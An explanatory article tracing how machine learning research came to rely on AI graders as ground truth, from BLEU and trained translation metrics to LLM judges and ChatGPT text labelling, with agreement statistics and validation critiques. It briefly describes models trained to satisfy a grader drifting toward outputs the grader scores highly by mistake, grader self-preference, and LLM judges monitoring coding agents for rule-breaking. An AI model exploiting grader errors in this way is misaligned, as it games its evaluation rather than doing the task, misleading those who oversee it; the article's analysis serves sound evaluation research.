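# How Machine Learning Came to Treat AI Graders as Ground Truth

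## What an AI grader is, and what counts as ground truth

An AI grader is a trained model whose verdict on some output stands in for a human verdict. The output is usually text from another model, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. Some graders are small models trained for one kind of scoring, such as the metrics that rate translations. Others are reward models, which learn from preferences to score replies, so that developers can train a second model to earn higher scores. The LLM judge, now the usual choice for evaluating chatbots, is a large language model (LLM) with a written instruction to score, label or compare outputs. Researchers once got nearly all such verdicts from people. They now leave much of this work to graders, and often they no longer ask whether a grader's verdict is right.

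In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people and 21 LLM judges to compare two answers to a user who greets a chatbot with "Hello there Obi One Kenobi". Answer A corrects the user, explains that it comes from an artificial intelligence called "Obi", and offers help. Answer B plays along as the Jedi Master and asks what brings the visitor to this planet. Six people picked B and the seventh picked neither. Twelve models picked A and nine picked B. The item's label in the source dataset is B, so by that label twelve models were wrong.

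People and models mostly agreed on the qualities of the two answers. All seven people and 18 of the 21 models judged B more creative, and the other three models gave no consistent verdict. People and models seem to have disagreed about whether the greeting called for creativity. Cao and colleagues chose nearly all their items because the models had split on them, so this item doesn't show how often people and models disagree.

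### Formats and uses

Most LLM judges use one of three formats set out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, still lists the same three formats.

The Obi-Wan item is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge model gets a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues prompt the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and then a letter for its verdict. Comparing every pair gets expensive as chatbots are added, because six chatbots make 15 pairs for every question and twenty make 190.

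Single answer grading avoids that problem by having the judge model score each answer on its own, typically from 1 to 10. But two answers of slightly different quality can easily get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to change more than comparisons do when a different model is the judge.

Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either format, and an example from the same paper shows why that helps. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. When GPT-4 compared the answers, it multiplied correctly but added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295, and judged the second chatbot right. When the researchers gave it the problem alone, it answered 280. Across ten maths questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the ordinary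 prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions, in a separate step, so no person had to supply the right answer.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, fit the formats into one line:

R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ)

Here J is the judge model, each C is a candidate output, and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. The task is single-answer grading with one candidate, pairwise comparison with two, and sorting a list with more than two.

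How researchers use R matters more here than the format does. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) discusses three uses. Researchers report verdicts as results, for instance as an average score or as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system's answers win. They use verdicts to label thousands of texts that annotators would otherwise have labelled by hand. They also train models on verdicts, either through a reward model or by turning a judge model's preferences into training data, which researchers call AI feedback.

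### Ground truth as a role

Ground truth is the set of labels that researchers use to mark everything else right or wrong, and that nobody checks in turn. Labels become ground truth because somebody decides to use them that way. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of chatbot answers. One of them agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and the researchers dropped that person's labels. The remaining five still agreed only moderately, mostly because one called a tie where another picked a winner. The researchers used their 600 verdicts as the ground truth for scoring six LLM judges. The agreement figures don't show whether the dropped annotator was careless or had a taste that many real users share.

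Human labels don't always survive a second look either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), an independent judge went back over a sample of disagreements between a human assessor and GPT-4o, and fully matched GPT-4o on 51 percent of them and the human on 31 percent. Another item from Cao and colleagues has a user asking a chatbot for a reminder, in 30 minutes, to pick up milk. Answer A explains that a language model has no sense of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. Answer B simply promises the reminder. Four of the seven people preferred the promise. The dataset's label is A, which makes most of the human raters wrong. (The label has a case, since a chatbot without a timer can't keep the promise.)

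An AI grader can fill this role in three ways, and they carry different risks.

Researchers may report an AI grader's scores without any human check on the outputs it scored. Often a validation study has compared the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on the same items, but it covered other outputs. Zheng and colleagues collected human votes on MT-Bench answers from six chatbots, then relied on that study to publish GPT-4's scores for several further models. If a grader goes wrong on the new outputs, readers get a wrong number and can't tell.

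Researchers may also validate other graders against AI labels. Cao and colleagues tested their 21 judge models on 17 public datasets, and they disclose in an appendix that AI produced the labels in two of these, UltraFeedback and Nectar. On Nectar the judge models averaged 64 percent accuracy, which rose to 75 percent after the researchers fitted new weights for qualities of an answer such as clarity and detail. This gain means a closer match with AI preferences, which tend to favour wordier answers, rather than with human ones. The paper's headline average combines results from human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets.

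Developers may also train a model to satisfy the grader. Training pushes the model toward whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, and nothing in the training process can show that a score is wrong. Developers can still have people try the finished model, which may reveal the grader's mistakes.

A team can use an AI grader without treating it as ground truth. If the team has people re-mark a sample of the grader's verdicts and uses their marks to correct its results, the human marks are still its ground truth.

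### Measuring agreement

A validation study usually reports its result as a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found three such measures common enough to compare across studies: the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation.

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but two raters who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for that:

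kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) treats values above 0.8 as strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

As an invented example, suppose that a person and a grader each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

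| | Grader: acceptable | Grader: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: acceptable | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Person: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the grader agree on 80 of the 100 answers, 75 that both accept and 5 that both reject. By chance, both would choose "acceptable" 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 percent of the time and "unacceptable" 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. The grader caught only 5 of the 10 answers the person rejected, and 15 of the 20 answers it rejected were ones the person had accepted. A grader that marked every answer acceptable would agree with the person 90 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

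A gap like this appeared in a real study, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), where two models each matched human ratings 79 percent of the time, but the kappas between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. Correcting for chance lowers the agreement figure less when the labels are more evenly split. In *The Culture Within* (2026), annotators and an LLM judge agreed on 85.7 percent of verdicts about whether a response fitted a cultural norm. The annotators said yes 59.0 percent of the time and the judge 48.6 percent, so chance agreement was about 0.50 and kappa was 0.72, which matches the figure in the paper.

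When one label is very rare, kappa can be low even if raters agree on almost every item. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), LLM judges looked for rule-breaking by coding agents. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The researchers attribute the low values to the statistic, because when almost every item is a non-violation, chance agreement is close to 1 and a few disagreements greatly reduce kappa. This effect is real, and Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. But a grader meant to catch rare violations still needs to be shown catching some, and high raw agreement on non-violations is no evidence of that.

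An agreement rate and a kappa are also comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with their own estimate of chance agreement, one third, 85 percent would give a kappa of about 0.78. The likelier cause is that their agreement rate excludes items that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. Their advice to report kappa as well is sound, but the 0.48 doesn't measure how much of the 85 percent is due to chance.

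A grader's kappa on one dataset is also a poor guide to its kappa on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and second from last on JudgeBench, where they mark objective correctness. In the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked altered ones.

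For graders that give scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. A grader that always scores two points higher than the person has a perfect correlation and an agreement rate of zero. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* reports rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 between people and models, mostly higher than the kappas. The models ranked items in roughly the same order as people did but did not give the same scores.

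All of these figures depend on what the researchers compare. They can check whether the grader matches people on single outputs (the item level) or only whether it ranks whole systems as people do (the system level). Suppose chatbots X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and people and the grader each prefer X on 60 of them. The win rates match exactly, yet the grader might agree with people on as few as 20 questions. A weighted coin that picked X 60 percent of the time would agree with them on about 52.

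A leaderboard may need a grader to be accurate only at the system level, because random errors cancel out in the average. Data labelling and training depend on individual verdicts, so they need accuracy at the item level. Systematic errors don't cancel out at either level, such as those from self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own or related models' outputs higher than other raters do.

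### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms heavy is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but they aren't valid, because they don't match the person's actual weight. Chehbouni and colleagues tie reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but doesn't remove the four-kilogram error.

Norman and colleagues found that a grader can be consistent and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small judge model, scored 0.992 for consistency with itself across repeated runs. But when the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if order had no effect. They ran all the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output,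 so a high consistency score was close to guaranteed. Researchers still often report consistency alone when they validate a judge model.

Validity is harder to establish, because someone first has to decide what the grader should measure. Researchers usually skip this step and correlate the grader's scores with human labels, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that those labels may be invalid or measure something else. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that many studies use to validate LLM judges. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once, and their instructions defined fluency as well-written, grammatical sentences. Later studies had models grade "fluency" from 1 to 3, from 1 to 100, or by choosing between two summaries. One of those studies used its own definition, and another gave the model none. A high correlation with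 the human ratings would still mean that the two sets of scores reflected something in common, but it might not be fluency.

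## Machine translation: BLEU and the trained metrics that followed it

Machine translation researchers adopted an automatic substitute for human judgment two decades before LLM judges, and argued over its validity for most of that time. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced the score in *Bleu* (2002). BLEU counts matching words and uses no trained model, so it isn't an AI grader, but researchers treated it much as they now treat LLM judges. A small validation study found excellent agreement with human judgments, and most translation papers then reported BLEU scores without any human evaluation. Other researchers kept testing BLEU, but their results had little effect on what those papers reported.

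### How BLEU works

BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches one or more reference translations written by people. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n words, and treats punctuation marks as words. For each length from one word to four, it calculates precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also appear in a reference.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through a real example. Four reference translations describe a man named Orejuela, who looked calm on his way to a plane bound for Miami. The machine translation begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida."

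| Length of n-gram | In the machine's version | Matching a reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Three of the 18 single words, counting punctuation, fail to match: "when", "taken" and the second comma. The second comma fails because no reference has two commas, and a rule called clipping counts an n-gram's matches only up to the most times it appears in any one reference. Without clipping, a translation consisting of "the" repeated twenty times would have perfect one-word precision.

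Precision alone would also favour very short translations, which have fewer chances to go wrong. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here c is the length of the machine's translation, r is the length of the closest reference, and p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. In the example both lengths are 18, so BP is 1 and the score is about 0.42, which most papers would print as 42. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula, so a published BLEU score describes a system's translations as a whole rather than any single sentence.

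### The original validation study

Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three by machine systems and two by human translators. Twenty people, ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers, rated 250 translations on a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings of the five sets correlated with their BLEU scores at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

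Five data points are weak evidence, and two of them were human translators, who had BLEU scores of 0.19 and 0.26, while the machines scored between 0.05 and 0.09. Any measure that separated human translations from the machine translations of 2002 would have correlated strongly with the judges' ratings. More usefully, BLEU also ranked the three machines in the same order as the English-speaking judges did.

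### Why papers came to need a BLEU score

Research funders had a practical reason to like BLEU. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded translation research through its TIDES programme, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran a yearly evaluation for it. Two judges scored each translated sentence for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it kept. This kind of human evaluation is slow and expensive, and Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008) add in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology* that it is hard to do reliably. BLEU costs almost nothing once reference translations exist, and gives the same result every time. With a fixed test set, a funder could use it to compare rival teams, or this year's systems with last year's, on one scale.

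BLEU was even more useful to developers, who tuned a system by trying many settings and keeping the ones that raised its BLEU score. No panel of judges could have scored every attempt. BLEU was therefore already a training target as well as a measure. Most of the fully automatic systems in NIST's 2005 Arabic evaluation had been tuned this way.

Academic competitions also used BLEU, though the main one never relied on it alone. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes a contest for 14 teams. Koehn and Monz, who ran it, scored the entries with BLEU and also had people rate their fluency and adequacy. Their workshop grew into the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which still collects human ratings.

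By 2010, the field expected translation papers to use BLEU, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main language-processing conferences, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history by Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen. In a blog post, *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that such metrics didn't mean much but used them because they made it easy to publish and win grants. In 2017, a conference reviewer said they were suspicious of a paper because it reported scores from METEOR, a rival metric, but none from BLEU.

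### Evidence against BLEU

BLEU checks word order only within matching n-grams. Callison-Burch and colleagues cut the Orejuela translation between any two neighbouring words that didn't appear together in a reference, then shuffled the pieces. At least 40,320 orderings get the same score as the original, including one that starts "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm". Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" doesn't change the score either, because neither word had matched a reference.

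No real system would produce these sentences, so actual entries provide stronger evidence. In NIST's 2005 Arabic evaluation, the entry that people rated best of seven came sixth by BLEU. One of its sentences had an Iranian official who "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". The translation was good, but BLEU gave those words no credit. The entry was also unusual because English speakers without the Arabic text had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in adequacy ratings across all seven entries, and 87 percent when that entry was excluded.

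Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system whose training data they had cut until its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score implied. BLEU seemed to favour statistical systems, which built their output from phrases in human translations.

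BLEU's defenders usually say that its inventors meant it for developers comparing versions of similar systems. Papineni and colleagues did present it as a way to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", and even Callison-Burch and colleagues accept it for tuning, for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems of the same type. Their 87 percent figure supports this, because the six remaining entries were all statistical systems trained on the same texts.

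Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) examined how well BLEU agrees with human evaluation, using 284 correlations from 34 papers. He adopted thresholds from medicine, counting correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 up to 0.85 as medium. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but those for single texts and for software that writes text from data were poor. He concluded that developers could use BLEU to diagnose problems in their systems, but that papers shouldn't base their main claims on it.

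Even at the system level, the correlations varied widely. WMT compared BLEU with human rankings for German-to-English and English-to-German news every year from 2007 to 2016. The correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.90, and only six of the 20 reached 0.70, all from 2013 onward. A developer who relied on BLEU in a given year couldn't have known how well it matched human rankings that year. Reiter also points out that none of the 34 papers compared BLEU with the experience of real users. Medical researchers accept a stand-in such as viral load only after trials link it to patients' health, but BLEU's validation studies compared it with ratings, mostly by paid raters or researchers.

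The defence looks weaker still after *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), in which Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn checked 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 contest to see whether a difference in BLEU went with a difference that human raters could detect. When BLEU showed a statistically significant gap of less than three points, raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Gaps of three to five points were still misleading in about a quarter. When BLEU showed no significant gap, raters preferred one of the two systems half the time. Most papers of the period claimed gains of one or two points, a size at which raters confirmed an improvement only about half the time.

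The pattern held when Mathur and colleagues kept only neural systems built by researchers, so BLEU was unreliable even among systems of broadly the same type. Some of BLEU's apparent errors may be errors in the human ratings, which can miss small but real differences. Most of the pairs also came from different teams, and BLEU may be better at comparing two versions of one system. Neither caveat supports a paper's claim to beat a rival system because it scored one BLEU point higher.

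Mathur and colleagues also explain why BLEU's yearly correlations were so high. One very bad system can produce a high correlation on its own, because almost any metric will place it last. For English to German in 2019, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems and 0.81 without the two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. The two human translators in the 2002 study probably raised BLEU's correlation in a similar way, as outliers at the top of the scale.

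### What papers did with the evidence

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them. In 74.3 percent, overall quality was measured by BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation, and that share rose to 82.1 percent in 2019 and 2020. Researchers meanwhile proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better, but 89 percent of these never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences other than the ones that proposed them.

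Statistical testing also declined. At its peak in 2011, 65 percent of papers tested whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, but the practice dropped sharply after 2016. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, often without confirming that both teams had computed BLEU the same way. A BLEU score depends on how a team splits text into words and handles capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues scored one set of Japanese-to-English translations under several common settings and got scores from 25.5 to 27.8, a wider gap than the improvement many papers reported.

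A significance test wouldn't have fixed everything. In WMT's 2020 contest for Japanese to English, a system called NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku University and its partners by 26.6 to 25.5, and the difference was statistically significant. People ranked the Tohoku system first. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU because it let them compare results with older work and because a BLEU point felt familiar. It remains the most common metric in translation papers, as Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*

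### From counting words to imitating raters

BLEU gives no credit for "will not attend" in place of "would boycott" because it has no representation of meaning. Pretrained language models do have one, and in 2020 two groups used them to build trained metrics. Google's BLEURT takes a translation and its reference and outputs a score. COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, also takes the source text. Both are AI graders in the full sense, models trained on human-rated translations to predict the rating a person would give.

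The yearly WMT contests supplied much of the training data. COMET-22, a later version, was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and on a second collection. Human ratings, which had mainly been used to test metrics, were now also used to train them. A trained metric can learn the raters' blind spots along with their skill, and testing it against similar raters won't reveal the mistakes it shares with them.

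A related metric, CometKiwi, compares the translation with the source alone and needs no reference. Scoring therefore no longer requires human work, and anyone can grade a translation of a text that nobody has translated by hand. The metric is also easy to build into a translation system, which can generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

Researchers then began prompting general-purpose models instead of training a metric. In 2023 Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann of Microsoft introduced GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to rate a translation, with or without a reference. On data from WMT's 2022 contest, its ranking of translation systems agreed with expert annotators' ranking more closely than any earlier metric's did. They claimed this only for whole systems in three language pairs, not for single sentences. GEMBA is an LLM judge, and it appeared at about the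 same time as the chatbot graders.

### The yearly test against people

WMT has publicly tested translation metrics against new human ratings every year since 2007. Most fields that use LLM judges have no such test. A metric that did well on old ratings has to do well again on new systems, new texts and often new languages. Mathur and colleagues note that other metrics beat BLEU every time, and the organisers titled their 2022 results "Stop using BLEU".

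*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how 48 graders performed on 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers checked how well each grader ranked both whole systems and different translations of the same passage.

Graders built on large language models ranked highest at evaluating whole systems. On single passages, the top metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, ahead of both the LLM graders and the trained metrics that had led in recent years. These three older metrics compare a translation with a reference and have no training on human ratings. chrF, from 2015, just counts matching runs of characters. Lavie and colleagues call the single-passage result surprising and don't have a full explanation.

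Special test sets that year showed that graders also gave credit to fluent text that had little to do with the source, had a systematic gender bias, and agreed poorly with human judgments in languages with little training data. The first weakness is serious when grading LLM translations, because bad ones often read well.

Researchers have also begun to rank graders alongside human annotators. For most languages in 2025, WMT collected two human judgments of each translation, so that one could serve as ground truth and the other could be scored against it like a metric. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), by Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, made similar comparisons on earlier WMT data and found that the best metrics often ranked level with human annotators or above them. It warned against concluding that metrics had reached human level. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann,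 Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than human annotators matched each other. WMT's findings for 2026, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

A grader can beat a person in this kind of test without any special insight. Each annotator's scores reflect their own strictness and mistakes. A grader that predicts what a typical annotator would give avoids some of that noise, so it can match the first annotator better than the second annotator does. This gets easier the less the annotators agree. Such a grader helps someone who would otherwise hire one annotator, but the ground truth is still the annotators' opinion, and the grader gets no credit for catching an error that they all miss.

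Even WMT has treated graders as ground truth. In one part of the 2025 test, systems had to correct faulty translations and were judged mainly by the change in COMET score. The organisers also used automatic metrics to help choose which translation systems people would evaluate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published those metric scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warning that they might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. They said that the human ranking was more reliable and would replace theirs. But if a system was wrongly excluded because of its metric scores, it would get no human ranking to correct the mistake. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in 2026, with no selection step.

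## Text labelling: ChatGPT compared with crowd workers

Labelling means sorting texts into categories, such as whether a tweet is about politics or whether a film review is positive. Social scientists use the labels to test hypotheses, and machine learning researchers use them to train and test models. In spring 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately than crowd workers, for about a thirtieth of the price. Crowd workers, who earn a small payment per task through an online platform, had begun to replace experts fifteen years earlier, also because they were cheaper.

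### From experts to crowds

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made the case for the earlier replacement of experts with crowd workers. They took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowd-work platform. They collected labels from ten workers for each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

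In one task, workers read 100 news headlines, such as "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'", and rated each from 0 to 100 for anger, fear and four other emotions. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.58 between one expert and the others. Averaging all ten workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.67, because many of their individual errors cancelled out. Snow and colleagues calculated that the average of four workers was about as good as one expert. Matching an expert took nine workers for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear.

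In another task, workers judged whether the second sentence in each of 800 pairs followed from the first. Their majority vote matched the expert label on 89.7 percent of pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91 to 96 percent. Workers also chose which sense of "president" was used in each of 177 passages, and their vote differed from the expert label only once. That passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and nine of the ten workers disagreed with the expert label, which was the head of a company.

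O'Connor worked at Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company that supported the research, so the study had a commercial interest behind it. Its design was still sound, because it checked the crowd against experts on every task. Snow and colleagues mention several earlier projects that collected labels on Mechanical Turk without expert labels for comparison, including one that used the workers' answers as its gold standard. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), the 2008 result led researchers to adopt crowdsourcing widely for training data and benchmarks.

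### Doubts about human evaluation

Researchers also hired crowd workers to judge text written by models, but by 2022 several studies had damaged confidence in those judgments. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers often failed to define the qualities they asked people to rate. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), untrained raters did no better than guessing when asked to tell text by GPT-3, an early large language model, from text by people. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) showed that ratings from Mechanical Turk workers were unreliable. *Non-repeatable Experiments and Non-reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reported that other researchers could rarely repeat a published human evaluation,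 and that the repeats often gave different results.

An LLM judge fixes only some of these faults. Its evaluations are easy to rerun, but using a model doesn't define a quality that researchers left undefined. Most of the evidence for these faults also came from cheap or careless human evaluation. Reiter describes a different response, in which researchers replace rating scales and crowd workers with knowledgeable people who mark specific errors in a text. That costs more, and by 2023 LLMs were a much less expensive option.

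### The Zurich study

Researchers had tried models as annotators before ChatGPT, with uneven results. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, had GPT-3 label 3,000 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. This cost $11.31, and they estimated that people would have charged at least $221. A small model trained on GPT-3's labels got 87.8 percent of test reviews right, compared with 88.5 percent for one trained on human labels. GPT-3 failed almost completely on a second task, which asked which of 64 relations held between two names in a sentence. A model trained on 384 of its labels scored under 0.2 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, while one trained on 704 human labels scored 34. GPT-3's prompt had room for only one example of each relation.

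*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) describes a larger test on 6,183 tweets and newspaper articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. Trained political science students had labelled the texts using a codebook, a document that defines each category. The researchers gave the same instructions to Mechanical Turk workers and to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used only workers in the United States who had Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90 percent.

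The simplest task was to decide whether a text was relevant to content moderation or, for tweets by members of Congress, to politics. Other tasks were to identify a tweet's topic, its stance on Section 230 (the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts), whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames it used. ChatGPT got no worked examples beyond those in the codebook.

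On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, compared with around nine cents for a crowd worker's. Gilardi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT "may already be a superior approach" to labelling on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and became a standard citation for researchers who wanted to label text with a model.

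### What the accuracy figures mean

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the trained students, whose labels served as the ground truth. The study could therefore show that ChatGPT came closer to trained annotators than crowd workers did, but not that it could replace trained annotators.

Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts that two students had labelled the same way. The students agreed 79 percent of the time on average, so about a fifth of the labels dropped out, probably including many of the hardest. The rule is reasonable because a disputed text has no obvious right answer, but a researcher who labels a whole collection has to label the disputed texts too, and the published accuracy doesn't cover them. ChatGPT also tended to be more accurate on tasks where the students agreed more, which suggests that it would have done worse on the excluded texts.

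Even on the agreed texts, accuracy in labelling relevance varied from 83 percent on tweets from Congress to 81 percent on news articles, 70 percent on the older tweets about content moderation and 59 percent on tweets from 2023. Relevance has only two labels, so always choosing the more common one would score at least 50 percent. Gilardi and colleagues traced the worst result to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the instructions gave no example. They could find this problem because they had the students' labels for the new tweets, and a team that had trusted the results on the older tweets would have missed it.

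The study's second measure was intercoder agreement, which is the agreement rate between two annotators from the same group.

| Source of the two labels | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 56% |
| Two trained students | 79% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT, temperature 1 | 91% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT, temperature 0.2 | 97% |

Gilardi and colleagues report in their abstract that ChatGPT's agreement exceeded that of both crowd workers and trained annotators on every task. The human figures measure agreement between two different people, while ChatGPT's measure agreement between two runs of the same model. ChatGPT's figures therefore show that it was reliable, especially at the less random temperature setting of 0.2, but not that its labels were valid.

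The comparison also left out the main lesson of the 2008 study, that crowd labels become good when researchers pool them. Gilardi and colleagues collected two crowd labels per text and scored the workers individually. Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, reused the sentence pairs from 2008 and found that ChatGPT labelled 82 to 86 percent of them correctly, depending on the temperature. The average worker scored 84 percent and, by Li's count, the majority vote of ten workers scored 92 percent. With five votes per pair, the crowd scored about 85 percent, about the same as ChatGPT.

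Pooling helps less when most workers don't know the answer. Li also used six multiple-choice quizzes, and ChatGPT beat the crowd's majority vote on four of them, including Chinese vocabulary, medicine and the Japanese names of Pokémon. It lost on English word analogies and on science.

ChatGPT's labels were cheaper than crowd workers', but the advantage depended partly on when the comparison was made. The crowd labels from 2008 cost about an eighth of a cent each, less than ChatGPT's in 2023. The 2008 tasks were simpler, and many researchers have since begun paying crowd workers closer to a normal wage, often around $15 an hour.

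### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Within weeks of the Zurich study, another team found signs that crowd workers were using ChatGPT themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that crowd workers had written for a 2019 study, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It flagged between 33 and 46 percent of them as ChatGPT's, depending on the confidence threshold. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

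The sample was small, but a follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, gave similar results. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers directly asked some of them not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy text from. Estimated use fell from 27.6 percent to 15.9 percent. Asking workers afterwards was little help, because only 11 of the 31 who showed the most reliable signs of having used a model admitted it.

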